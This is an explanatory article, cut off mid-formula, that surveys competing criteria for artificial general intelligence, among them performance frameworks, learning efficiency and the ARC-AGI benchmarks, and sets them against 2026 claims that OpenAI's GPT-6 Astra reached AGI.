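# Criteria for artificial general intelligence: autonomy, self-directed learning and dependence on human knowledge

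## What the criteria measure and where human knowledge enters a learning system

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly the breadth of human cognitive ability. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one job, such as playing chess. The term AGI caught on around the turn of the century among computer scientists who thought their field had neglected the goal of building broadly capable machines, and several companies now name AGI as their goal. People still disagree about what a machine would have to do to qualify. Some require only good performance across a wide range of tasks. Others require the machine to learn something new with little help, direct its own learning, or go beyond what its human-made training data contained.

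One system passes a medical licensing exam after reading everything written about medicine. Another learns to play a video game well after some minutes of pressing keys, without being given a description of the game, its rules or its aim. Which of them has shown general intelligence?

Some criteria for AGI measure what a system can do, while others consider how it acquired the ability. Meredith Ringel Morris of Google DeepMind said in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that her team had graded AI systems on what they demonstrably do and set aside how they do it. A patient with a correct diagnosis, for example, has little reason to care where it came from. In the same article, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected that exams such as the bar do not distinguish an AI that regurgitates its training data from one that learns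 flexibly. When a person passes an exam, we infer abilities it did not test, because we know what else people with such scores can do. That inference may not hold for a machine. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six leading models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, although two of them top its index of AI capabilities.

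Both the exam and the game in the thought experiment have real counterparts. For the exam, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second both in factual knowledge and on HLE-Diamond, a hard test of reasoning and knowledge. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a benchmark for the game in March. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, has a handful of keys, an undo and a click, and must find out by trial and error what the keys do and what counts as winning. The best models scored below 1% at launch. Six months later, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in one software set-up and 99.9% in another, where it also needed fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of the levels.

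The same few models now do well at both, but this has not settled the argument. ARC Prize called the result a milestone but declined to call Astra an AGI, because the games are small and have fixed rules and a fixed end, unlike most situations people face. Understanding the remaining disagreement requires knowing where a model's abilities come from.

### How a current model is made and used

A large language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which start at random values. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts each next piece of a huge body of mostly human-made text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the predictions a little better. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which documents an openly released model, reports training on 7.1 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words),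 followed by about 100 billion more from a mixture heavy in science and reasoning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages, describes the resulting base model as having a great deal of knowledge but almost no ability to use it on command.

Those later stages are called post-training. Engineers first train the model further on demonstrations, which are instructions paired with good responses. They then train it on human preferences. In the standard recipe described by the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model generates several responses to a request, people rank them, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict the rankings. The reward model then replaces the human judges during reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error that makes responses with higher rewards more likely. For mathematics and programming, a verifier can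 replace the reward model. A verifier is anything outside the learner that reliably determines whether an answer is right, such as a proof checker.

Reinforcement learning matters for the dispute because the model trains on its own attempts instead of copying text. It is less clear how much this reduces its dependence on human sources. *What Broke & Why* says that the method "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes", and the first attempts come from a model already trained on human writing. But this limit loosens over many rounds of training, because each round changes which attempts the model makes next.

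Once the model is in use, its weights usually stay fixed. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, conclude that deployed models learn essentially nothing, and that the learning happens elsewhere, when engineers collect data, choose a training recipe and build the next version. Yet GPT-6 Astra does get better at an unfamiliar game while playing it, through in-context learning, which means improving at a task from examples or feedback in the current input, with no change to the weights. What Astra has found out about a game is kept in its notes and earlier reasoning, and is lost if the software drops them. Views differ on whether this counts as learning. Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is a related term for training across many tasks so that the system becomes better at learning new ones.

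The software just mentioned, called the harness, feeds observations to the model, carries its notes or memory forward and passes on its actions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much the harness can affect a model's score. The benchmark's official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew long. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, therefore had to work the game out afresh at each turn, and scored 13.3% on the public games. The same model scored 38.3% when its reasoning was kept and long records were summarised instead of cut.

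### Where human knowledge can enter

People put knowledge into such a system at seven points at least.

- *Training text.* The puzzles of earlier ARC tests store colours as numbers. When testers gave such a puzzle to Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, its reasoning correctly paired green with 3 and magenta with 6, though nothing in the prompt had mentioned the code or the test. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as strong evidence of contamination, the presence of test answers or their close relatives in the training data.
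- *Demonstrations.* Many robots learn from teleoperation, in which a person steers the machine's limbs and the robot trains on the resulting motor commands. Dupoux and colleagues point out that this spares the robot a problem every child has to solve, namely how to turn the sight of someone else's movement into a movement of one's own.
- *Rewards and verifiers.* A programmer writes the tests that decide whether a model's code works. The model never sees a correct program, but the tests contain the programmer's idea of what a correct one does.
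- *Choice of tasks and environments.* A developer who wants a high score on undescribed games can generate thousands of lookalikes and train on those. Nobody shows the model a solution, and still the developer has told it a good deal about what is coming.
- *Architecture and learning rule.* CompressARC, a small system by Isaac Liao and colleagues, trains on one puzzle at a time with no pretraining and no outside data. ARC Prize reports that it solves 20–34% of the first ARC test and about 4% of the second. The human text is gone, but people still designed the network and gave it its objective, which rewards short descriptions of the puzzle.
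- *Harness.* Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built a harness that makes a model proceed like a physicist: write the game's mechanism down as a program, test the program against what happens, and plan inside it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way, with its weights untouched. (Games that went badly got a second run at a higher effort setting, and the better score counted.)
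- *Guidance during use.* Users steer a model with instructions, hints and corrections. Even the official prompt for the undescribed games contains a little help: "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

The entries differ greatly in how much human knowledge they supply, and the amount can vary even within a single entry. The two settings that OpenAI switched on returned the model's own thoughts to it and contained no advice about games. The harness of Zeng and colleagues contains a method of inquiry that took people centuries to work out. Other harnesses contain narrower advice. *ARC-AGI-3* describes one whose builders had studied three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. A high score with that harness reflects the builders' knowledge more than the model's ability.

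Excluding one source of human knowledge does not exclude the others, as CompressARC shows. Anyone who reports that a system learned "without human knowledge" should therefore say which sources were excluded. For the exam-passing system in the opening contrast, the most important source is plainly the training text. The game-playing system may depend much less on that text for the particular game, but it may depend heavily on the similar games it practised on, or on its harness.

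### Three senses of autonomy

OpenAI's charter uses the phrase "highly autonomous systems" in its definition of AGI. Other definitions also require autonomy, but the word does not mean the same thing in all of them.

Operational autonomy is the ability to complete a given task without human intervention along the way. For example, a supervisor in a microbiology laboratory might ask an AI assistant one evening which of forty compounds slows the growth of a certain bacterium. An assistant with operational autonomy could prepare the plates, photograph them, discard any spoiled ones and write up the answer by morning.

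Suppose one strain grows in smudged colonies and the assistant keeps miscounting them. With learning autonomy, it would decide for itself what to learn, from what data and when, without engineers arranging it. It would notice the errors, decide to practise on that strain, pick the plates to practise on, and count better from then on. Goal autonomy means setting one's own goals instead of pursuing goals given from outside. The assistant would show goal autonomy if it chose to drop the forty compounds and find out why some colonies grow in rings.

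Each of these kinds of autonomy can occur alone. An assistant with only operational autonomy could run the nightly screen for a year without getting better at counting the smudged strain. With only learning autonomy, it would train itself to count better, but a technician would have to load every plate and the supervisor would still choose the question. An assistant with neither could still choose to study the rings while people carried out every experiment and engineers did all its retraining.

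Dupoux and colleagues, who are concerned with learning autonomy, identify three abilities that animals have and current AI lacks: selecting their own training data, switching between ways of learning, and sensing how well they are doing. The architecture they propose would supply all three, but people would still write the overall measure of success and the environments in which the system develops by hand. The system would therefore learn largely autonomously while pursuing an aim set by people.

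*ARC-AGI-3* lists goal-setting among the abilities its undescribed games test and calls it "a cornerstone of autonomy". But the designers have fixed what counts as winning in every game, and the player has to discover it. *Twin* (2026), which describes another system for these games, uses the more exact term "goal inference". A player's success without help is therefore almost no evidence of goal autonomy, but it does show operational autonomy. It also shows a modest form of learning autonomy, because the player chooses which moves to try and so which evidence it gets, though only within the one game and without lasting effect on its weights.

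### Four positions

Views on the criterion for AGI fall into four groups. The first is that a system is generally intelligent if it can do what people can do across a wide enough range of tasks, however it acquired the ability. The second is that general intelligence depends on efficient learning, measured by how little experience a system needs to acquire a new skill. The third is that a system must direct its own learning, so one that engineers must retrain whenever the world changes does not qualify. The fourth is that dependence on human knowledge either disqualifies a system or limits what it can achieve.

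Many people hold more than one of these views. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, which requires both breadth and efficiency. Dupoux and colleagues want self-directed learning, and they also list an inability to learn things beyond current human knowledge among the worries about today's models. The fourth view combines a definition, that borrowed knowledge disqualifies a system, with a prediction, that borrowed knowledge limits what a system can do. No experiment could refute the definition. Someone who thinks only performance matters can accept the prediction without contradiction, but would have to give it up if a model trained on human text went far enough beyond what humans knew.

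## The view that performance is enough

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a person and a machine, and has to tell which is which. Turing expected the objection that a machine might play well while doing something very different from human thinking. He answered that this need not trouble us if the machine can play well. We cannot look into other people's minds either, and we credit them with thought because of how they talk and behave.

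The imitation game has become a poor test of general intelligence. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI", notes that language models already pass some versions of it, and that in practice it often shows how easy people are to fool. But the paper keeps Turing's reasoning. Its first principle is that AGI should be defined by capabilities, not processes. What a machine can do is easier to measure than whether it thinks, and it matters more for the machine's effects on the world. Nobody has an agreed method for detecting consciousness in a machine. Current language models also perform well without learning the way people do, which suggests that brain-like learning is not necessary.

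Another argument for the principle answers the objection that a system must also understand what it is doing, or must have learned it in the right way. If a system without this quality fails at some task, testers can add that task to the test. If it never fails at any task, it is hard to say what the missing quality is.

The weak point in this argument is that no test contains every task. Knowing how a system works helps us predict how it will do on the tasks a test leaves out, which is why Melanie Mitchell distrusts exam results for machines. A defender of the performance view can accept this and still hold that knowledge of the mechanism is evidence about performance, not part of the definition of general intelligence.

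### Depth, breadth and autonomy

Morris and colleagues grade systems on two scales, performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill. For writing English, for example, they compare it only with fluent, literate adults. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given level of performance. The examples below are the ones they gave when the paper appeared.

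| Level | Performance required | Narrow system | General system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | none | calculator | people doing small jobs online through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none yet |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | image generators such as DALL-E 2 | none yet |
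| 4. Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | the chess computer Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5. Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | none yet (artificial superintelligence) |

A general system reaches a level by meeting its standard on most cognitive tasks, and it may do much better on some of them. Morris and colleagues think the "Competent AGI" level best matches most earlier ideas of AGI. They do not require physical skills, but they do require the ability to learn new skills and to know when to ask for help, because nobody can prepare a system in advance for every use. The performance view therefore includes learning, but only as one more ability that can be observed.

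The grid does not specify which tasks count or how many a system must pass, and Morris and colleagues offer no benchmark. They expect the pass mark to be very high but below 100%, since individual people have gaps too, and they want testers to keep adding tasks. Showing that a system is not an AGI is much easier under this scheme than showing that it is one, because a single kind of task that people can typically do and the system cannot is enough to rule it out. The generality scale is also coarse, with only two levels, "narrow" and "general". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this in 2025 and, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts, proposed five levels of generality based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered.

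Morris and colleagues rate operational autonomy on a separate scale from capability because it depends on a choice by designers and users. The scale runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. More capable systems make higher levels of autonomy possible, but people may still prefer a lower one. A learner driver, for example, needs a car without automation even if perfect self-driving cars are on sale. The risks depend on both capability and autonomy, so the same model is more dangerous as an unsupervised agent than as a program that summarises documents on request.

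This separates being allowed to work alone from being able to, since "autonomous" can mean either. Permission is plainly not a measure of intelligence, but the ability to work alone looks like a capability. Morris and colleagues partly concede this when they write that the higher levels may work well only if a system knows when to consult a person. Older usage was less strict about the separation. Shane Legg, who co-wrote the paper, suggested the term AGI in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), that book described AGI as having "autonomous self-control" and as able to learn to solve problems unknown when it was built.

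### A score out of 100

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, supply the list of tasks that the grid lacks. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results, and adapt the kinds of test used on people. They derive ten domains from the theory, each worth 10 points, and count a system that scores 100 as an AGI.

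| Domain | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | science, history, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | finding typing errors, understanding a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | working out an unstated rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | holding and reordering a list, following a film | 2 | 4 |
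| Long-term memory storage | recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | fluent recall without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | mental rotation, spotting what is odd in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | transcribing speech, keeping a beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | reading, reacting, moving a pointer | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each domain divides into narrower abilities with their own maximum. GPT-5's 4 points for vision, for instance, are 2 of 4 for perception, 2 of 3 for generating images, 0 of 2 for visual reasoning and 0 of 1 for scanning a complex picture. The whole sum for GPT-5 is then

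9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 57.

GPT-5 scores 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, the domains where a huge body of training text helps most. It scores 28 of the 70 points for the other seven domains, but those seven account for 19 of the 30 points it gained over GPT-4.

The zero for long-term memory storage is the most striking entry. The tests, which are not hard for people, include remembering the name of someone met the day before, the ending of a draft novel shown earlier, or a formatting rule agreed on that week. Hendrycks and colleagues call the deficit a form of amnesia, which forces the system to relearn its context in every interaction. Adding up the scores, as they do, can hide this deficit, since a system with full marks everywhere else and nothing for memory storage would score 90. They therefore recommend publishing the whole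 profile with the total, and admit that equal weighting is one reasonable choice among several.

They also warn against "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover a weakness. For example, it may use long inputs in place of lasting memory, or web search in place of reliable recall. Since they judge by performance, they need to explain why it matters that a system uses a workaround if it gets the job done. Their better answer also appeals to performance, since long inputs require a lot of computation and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. That claim can become outdated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an experimental feature of its coding tool that lets the model keep notes when its input fills up and search everything that came before. On the performance view, this should earn points for memory storage only if the model still remembers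 the formatting rule a week later.

### Profiles and unfamiliar work

DeepMind's March 2026 framework, by Burnell and colleagues, also has ten parts but no total score. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (of speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. Metacognition is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic faculties.

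A tester first gives the system a range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, and an independent party should audit them. The tester then gives the same tasks, under the same conditions and with the same tools, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. The resulting profile shows what share of the sample the system beats on each faculty. A system below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real work. A system above the median on all ten matches at least half of the sample on each faculty. This standard is easier to meet in one respect than that of Morris and colleagues, who compare a system with people skilled at the task.

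The framework was published with hypothetical example profiles and no results for any real system. Burnell and colleagues explain that good tests exist for problem solving, perception and knowledge of the world, but that many of these are public and there are large gaps for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition. The gap for learning is awkward for advocates of the performance view. They answer people who care about learning by saying that testers can measure it like any other ability, but in March 2026 they did not think they had the tests to do so.

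They also found it hard to say what is being tested. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often do not disclose the parts and people will use the whole. The intelligence credited to a model then depends on the software and tools around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. And when a system looks up a historical date, the result shows that it can search but reveals little about its memory.

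Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and co-founder of the research group Google Brain, proposed a test based on work rather than a list of faculties. He named it the Turing-AGI Test and described it in his newsletter in early 2026. A judge designs several days of work for either an AI or a skilled professional. The subject has a computer with internet access, a browser and video-call software. The judge might, for example, train the subject as a call-centre operator, then give it feedback as it takes calls. The AI passes if it does the job as well as the skilled person would.

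Ng chose this design because developers tune their models, at least indirectly, to published tests, and any fixed test covers only a narrow part of intelligence. A judge who can choose any job is much harder to prepare for. Ng also dropped the part of Turing's game that rewards deception, so the AI gains nothing by pretending to be human. Because the work begins with training, the test measures learning on the job, which a set of questions mostly doesn't. But each trial takes days and samples a single job, so a convincing verdict on generality would need many judges with very different ideas of what work to assign.

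### OpenAI's definition and the claim for Astra

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work. This too is a performance definition, since it doesn't specify how the systems acquire their abilities. Morris and colleagues approve of this, and of using economic value as a measure. But they point out that some abilities we associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear price, and that a system able to do a job may never be used for it, for legal or social reasons. They also place the charter's threshold near their "Virtuoso" level, well above "Competent AGI". Because the charter includes autonomy in its definition, a highly capable system that needed a person at every step would not qualify as AGI under the charter, though it might on the DeepMind grid.

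On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Asked when future observers would date AGI's arrival, he thought "it might be about this model". Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, connected the claim to the charter's wording. Brockman used the term more loosely in a report quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when a journalist asked whether this was a formal declaration, a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

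OpenAI did not show that Astra meets the charter's definition. That would require comparing it with people across most kinds of paid work. At launch, the company compared models with one another. The results show large gains, but the models still left much of the work unfinished. On AutomationBench, a test OpenAI lists under professional work, Astra scored 41.4%, against 18.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use and gives partial credit, it scored 72.6%. In Epoch AI's trial with real tasks, no model met the standard for an employee, which is also evidence against the claim.

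Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, replied the same day in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He called the model impressive and probably a genuine advance. He was especially pleased that it builds explicit symbolic models of the games it plays, an approach he had advocated for nearly a decade. But he wrote that nobody yet knew how robust this ability was, which he considered the key question. He expected the model to do best where answers can be checked and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He did not consider success on the ARC games proof of AGI, and he wanted to see Astra try the ten tasks from a bet he had made with the policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024.

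Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker NVIDIA, posted "AGI has arrived." Marcus answered that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". The consultancy Forrester, which reported the exchange in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, agreed that Huang had defined nothing. But it also accused Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he had co-written the ten-domain definition and was now pointing to a bet that includes feats closer to superintelligence.

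That charge has some merit, but the definition Marcus signed is demanding enough without the bet. It requires full marks, including for lasting memory, and Forrester itself observes that what Astra learns in a session "dies with the run". Forrester could declare AGI only because its threshold is low. Its first stage, published in August 2025, covers systems that work effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. Forrester deserves credit for writing the criteria down in advance, but a system limited to one domain and closely supervised lacks the breadth that "general" normally implies.

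Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. That is fair when someone claims AGI without stating a criterion. It does not apply to the frameworks that Morris, Hendrycks and Burnell each developed with colleagues, which set criteria by which Brockman or Huang could turn out to be wrong.

### Whether a score can tell ability from stored answers

The main objection to the performance view is that a machine might produce the right answers without any ability, because the answers are stored in it. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case, a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length and looks up each line. It would pass Turing's test, but hardly anyone would call it intelligent.

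Block's machine shows that perfect behaviour does not logically guarantee intelligence, but the machine could not exist. Even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point in a conversation, an interrogator could type a hundred words in 10<sup>100</sup> ways, and the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Any machine that could physically exist and cope with free questioning must therefore work out its replies somehow. Turing made a related point when he compared his game to an oral exam, in which the examiner finds out whether a student has understood something or learned it "parrot fashion".

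A fixed test gives no such protection. A few hundred published questions and their answers take up almost no space in a model trained on trillions of words, and they may have appeared many times in its training data. Hendrycks and colleagues advise testers to rephrase the questions or write similar new ones, and to check whether the model still scores as well.

OpenAI tested Astra on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. Because the models' training data might have included information about these older flaws, OpenAI built a second version using flaws from the preceding three months, June to August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on that version and Sol scored 5.5%.

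The drop is large, but it does not measure how much of the first score came from memory, because the newer flaws may be harder to exploit. Separating the two explanations would require old and new flaws that experts find equally difficult. The comparison between the models is easier to interpret. Sol appeared to have more than three quarters of Astra's ability on the old test but about a seventh on the new one, so the old scores would have badly misled anyone choosing between them.

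The remaining 39% is hard to attribute to stored answers. During the test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported before, so no training text could have described them. The same is true of a mathematical result that OpenAI published with the model. Mathematicians had proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 240 apart, and Astra helped reduce that distance to 186.

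Fresh tests therefore answer the objection, at least for the tasks they cover. Private tests can too, but under more conditions. Outsiders cannot inspect the questions and have to trust whoever wrote them, which is why Burnell and colleagues ask for an independent audit. The questions also reach the developer's servers the first time a tester uses them, and their secrecy then depends on the developer. Astra's record scores raised similar doubts. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported in October that independent researchers and benchmark creators attributed the scores to heavy prompt optimisation. That explanation is weak for the ARC games, where Astra did well even in the standard set-up.

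Neither kind of test measures how much practice a model had before reaching its score. A model trained on a hundred thousand tax returns may complete a new one correctly without having stored the answer. On the performance view, the model can do tax returns, and its practice doesn't count against it any more than a surgeon's does. But its success is poor evidence that it could learn an unfamiliar trade from a week's instruction.

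## The view that intelligence is efficient learning, and the ARC tests of it

The view that intelligence is efficient learning judges performance relative to the amount of practice behind it. If a clerk who has completed a hundred thousand tax returns and an apprentice who has completed ten do equally well on the next one, the apprentice has, on this view, shown more intelligence. The mathematics behind this view began with an attempt to define intelligence for any possible machine.

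### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, condensed a large collection of earlier definitions into a single phrase: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the phrase into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ ∈ E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's rule for choosing an action based on everything it has observed so far. An environment, μ, is anything that takes in the agent's actions and gives back observations and rewards. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces it. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is the sum of its expected rewards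 over all environments in E, with simple environments weighted more heavily than complex ones.

The weights fall quickly as descriptions get longer. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million. One environment with a 10-bit description therefore counts as much as 1,024 environments with 20-bit descriptions.

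The formula measures learning indirectly. Nobody tells the agent which environment it is in, and it usually collects less reward until it finds out, so fast learners score higher. But the formula has no term for what the agent knew at the start. If a builder had preloaded good responses to the thousand simplest environments, the agent would get the same credit as one that had worked them out.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Proving that a program is the shortest one for an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and Turing proved that no general procedure can identify which. In 2011, Legg and Joel Veness roughly approximated Υ by testing agents on randomly sampled short programs.

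The score also depends on the reference machine, meaning the programming language used to measure program length. In a language with a built-in command for chess, chess is a very simple environment and carries a large weight. Program lengths in any two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a translator between them, but a translator of 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of 2<sup>100</sup>. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that for any computable agent, however poor it looks to us, some choice of machine puts its score close to the maximum.

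### Skill, priors and practice

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. Chollet argued that a developer can bring a system to almost any level of skill at a fixed task. The developer can build the solution in, as the programmers of early chess computers did with their rules for judging positions, or supply so much practice that the system has seen something close to every situation it will meet. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of the game against itself. When OpenAI opened it to the public, some players found ways within days to beat it repeatedly.

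Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns priors and experience into skill at tasks that require generalisation. A prior is knowledge or bias that a learner has before it meets the task. For a single task, the core of Chollet's measure is a ratio:

generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

All three quantities are fractions of the information in the shortest program that does the task well enough. Generalisation difficulty is the share of that program missing from the simplest good account of the training examples. It is 0 if repeating what worked in training is enough and approaches 1 if the training examples hardly help. Priors are the share that the system contains before training. Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives during training, added up over every step. The full formula also weights each task by the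 value of the skill reached, and averages over tasks and possible courses of training.

Suppose three systems reach the same skill at a new card game, and let the generalisation difficulty be 0.6 for each of them. (The numbers are invented, and in a real case different training would usually change the difficulty too.)

| System | Priors | Experience | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 |
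| B | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 ÷ 1.2 = 0.5 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75 |

A and B start with equal knowledge and end with equal skill, but B needs almost four times the experience, so A is three times as intelligent on this measure. B's experience can exceed 1 because information that B fails to absorb is counted again the next time B receives it. C rates only half as high as A because it started with most of the knowledge the game requires, although it learns the game from the fewest hands and would rank first if only hands were counted.

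Like Legg and Hutter's formula, Chollet's ratio is defined in terms of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it. His practical alternative was a test for which everybody needs the same small set of priors. The psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler had described a few systems of "core knowledge" that people have from early infancy. The version of core knowledge in *ARC-AGI-3* covers objects that persist and can collide, basic geometry such as symmetry and the difference between inside and outside, simple physics such as gravity and bouncing, and the recognition that some things act with a purpose. The designers exclude letters, numerals, pictures of real things and conventions such as green for "go".

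Even if a test like this requires no other knowledge, a machine can still use some. A child and a language model may need the same priors to solve a puzzle, but the model may also have been trained on thousands of similar puzzles.

### The first two ARC tests

Chollet's 2019 paper introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, at most 30 by 30 cells. A hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to apply the rule to a new grid. A person needs about 30 seconds per task. The winners of the first public competition, in 2020, scored roughly 20% with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations.

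ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that language models' scores on the ARC test rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. Then, in December 2024, OpenAI's o3, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained it on the test's public practice tasks.

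ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format but harder rules. A person takes about five minutes to solve each task. The best competition entry that year solved 24% of the tasks. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

The foundation believes that practice accounts for part of this rise. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this could happen without the test leaking. A developer asks a model to invent more puzzles of the same kind and solve them, checks the solutions automatically, trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones, and repeats this a few million times. New puzzles are then so similar to those the model has practised on that it hardly has to adapt. Chollet had warned about skill gained in this way, and his own test turned out to be vulnerable to this kind of training.

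### Games without instructions

The third version replaced puzzles with games that each have several levels. The opening level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones. The designers checked novelty with a version of Chollet's own idea. They considered two games too similar if one program could play both and was less than half as long as two separate programs combined. They also ran random players for up to a million steps. A random player was not supposed to win a level more than once in 10,000 attempts, although opening levels can be easier. For example, random play wins the first level of a game called ls20 once in 355 attempts.

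There are 135 games. Twenty-five are public demonstrations, which the designers made easier. Another 55 are semi-private and are used to test commercial models, whose developers could in principle see the games pass through their servers. The last 55 are fully private and are used for the competition. The private games use mechanics that overlap little with the public ones, so that practice on the public set helps less.

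To measure human performance, the foundation brought 486 members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco, where they made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. They received a fee for a 90-minute session and $5 for every game they finished. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered it for the test only if at least two of them completed every level. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person would solve them all. Many games had six or more successful players. In its July analysis of the benchmark, OpenAI estimated from the published logs that the average tester would score about 48% on the public games.

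### The action-efficiency score

A player is efficient if it needs few actions. For each level, the score compares the number of actions the machine took, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*. The baseline comes from the people who completed the level on their first try, ranked by how few actions they used, and is the count of the one in the middle. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the score for level *l* as

S<sub>l</sub> = min(1.15, h<sub>l</sub> / a<sub>l</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

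A machine that needs twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. The squaring is there to punish blind trial and error. The cap stops a lucky shortcut on one level from dominating the result. (The accompanying text puts the maximum for a level at 115%, while the printed equation, which squares the cap, allows 132%.)

Later levels count for more. In a game with *n* levels of which the machine completes the first *k*, the score for the game is

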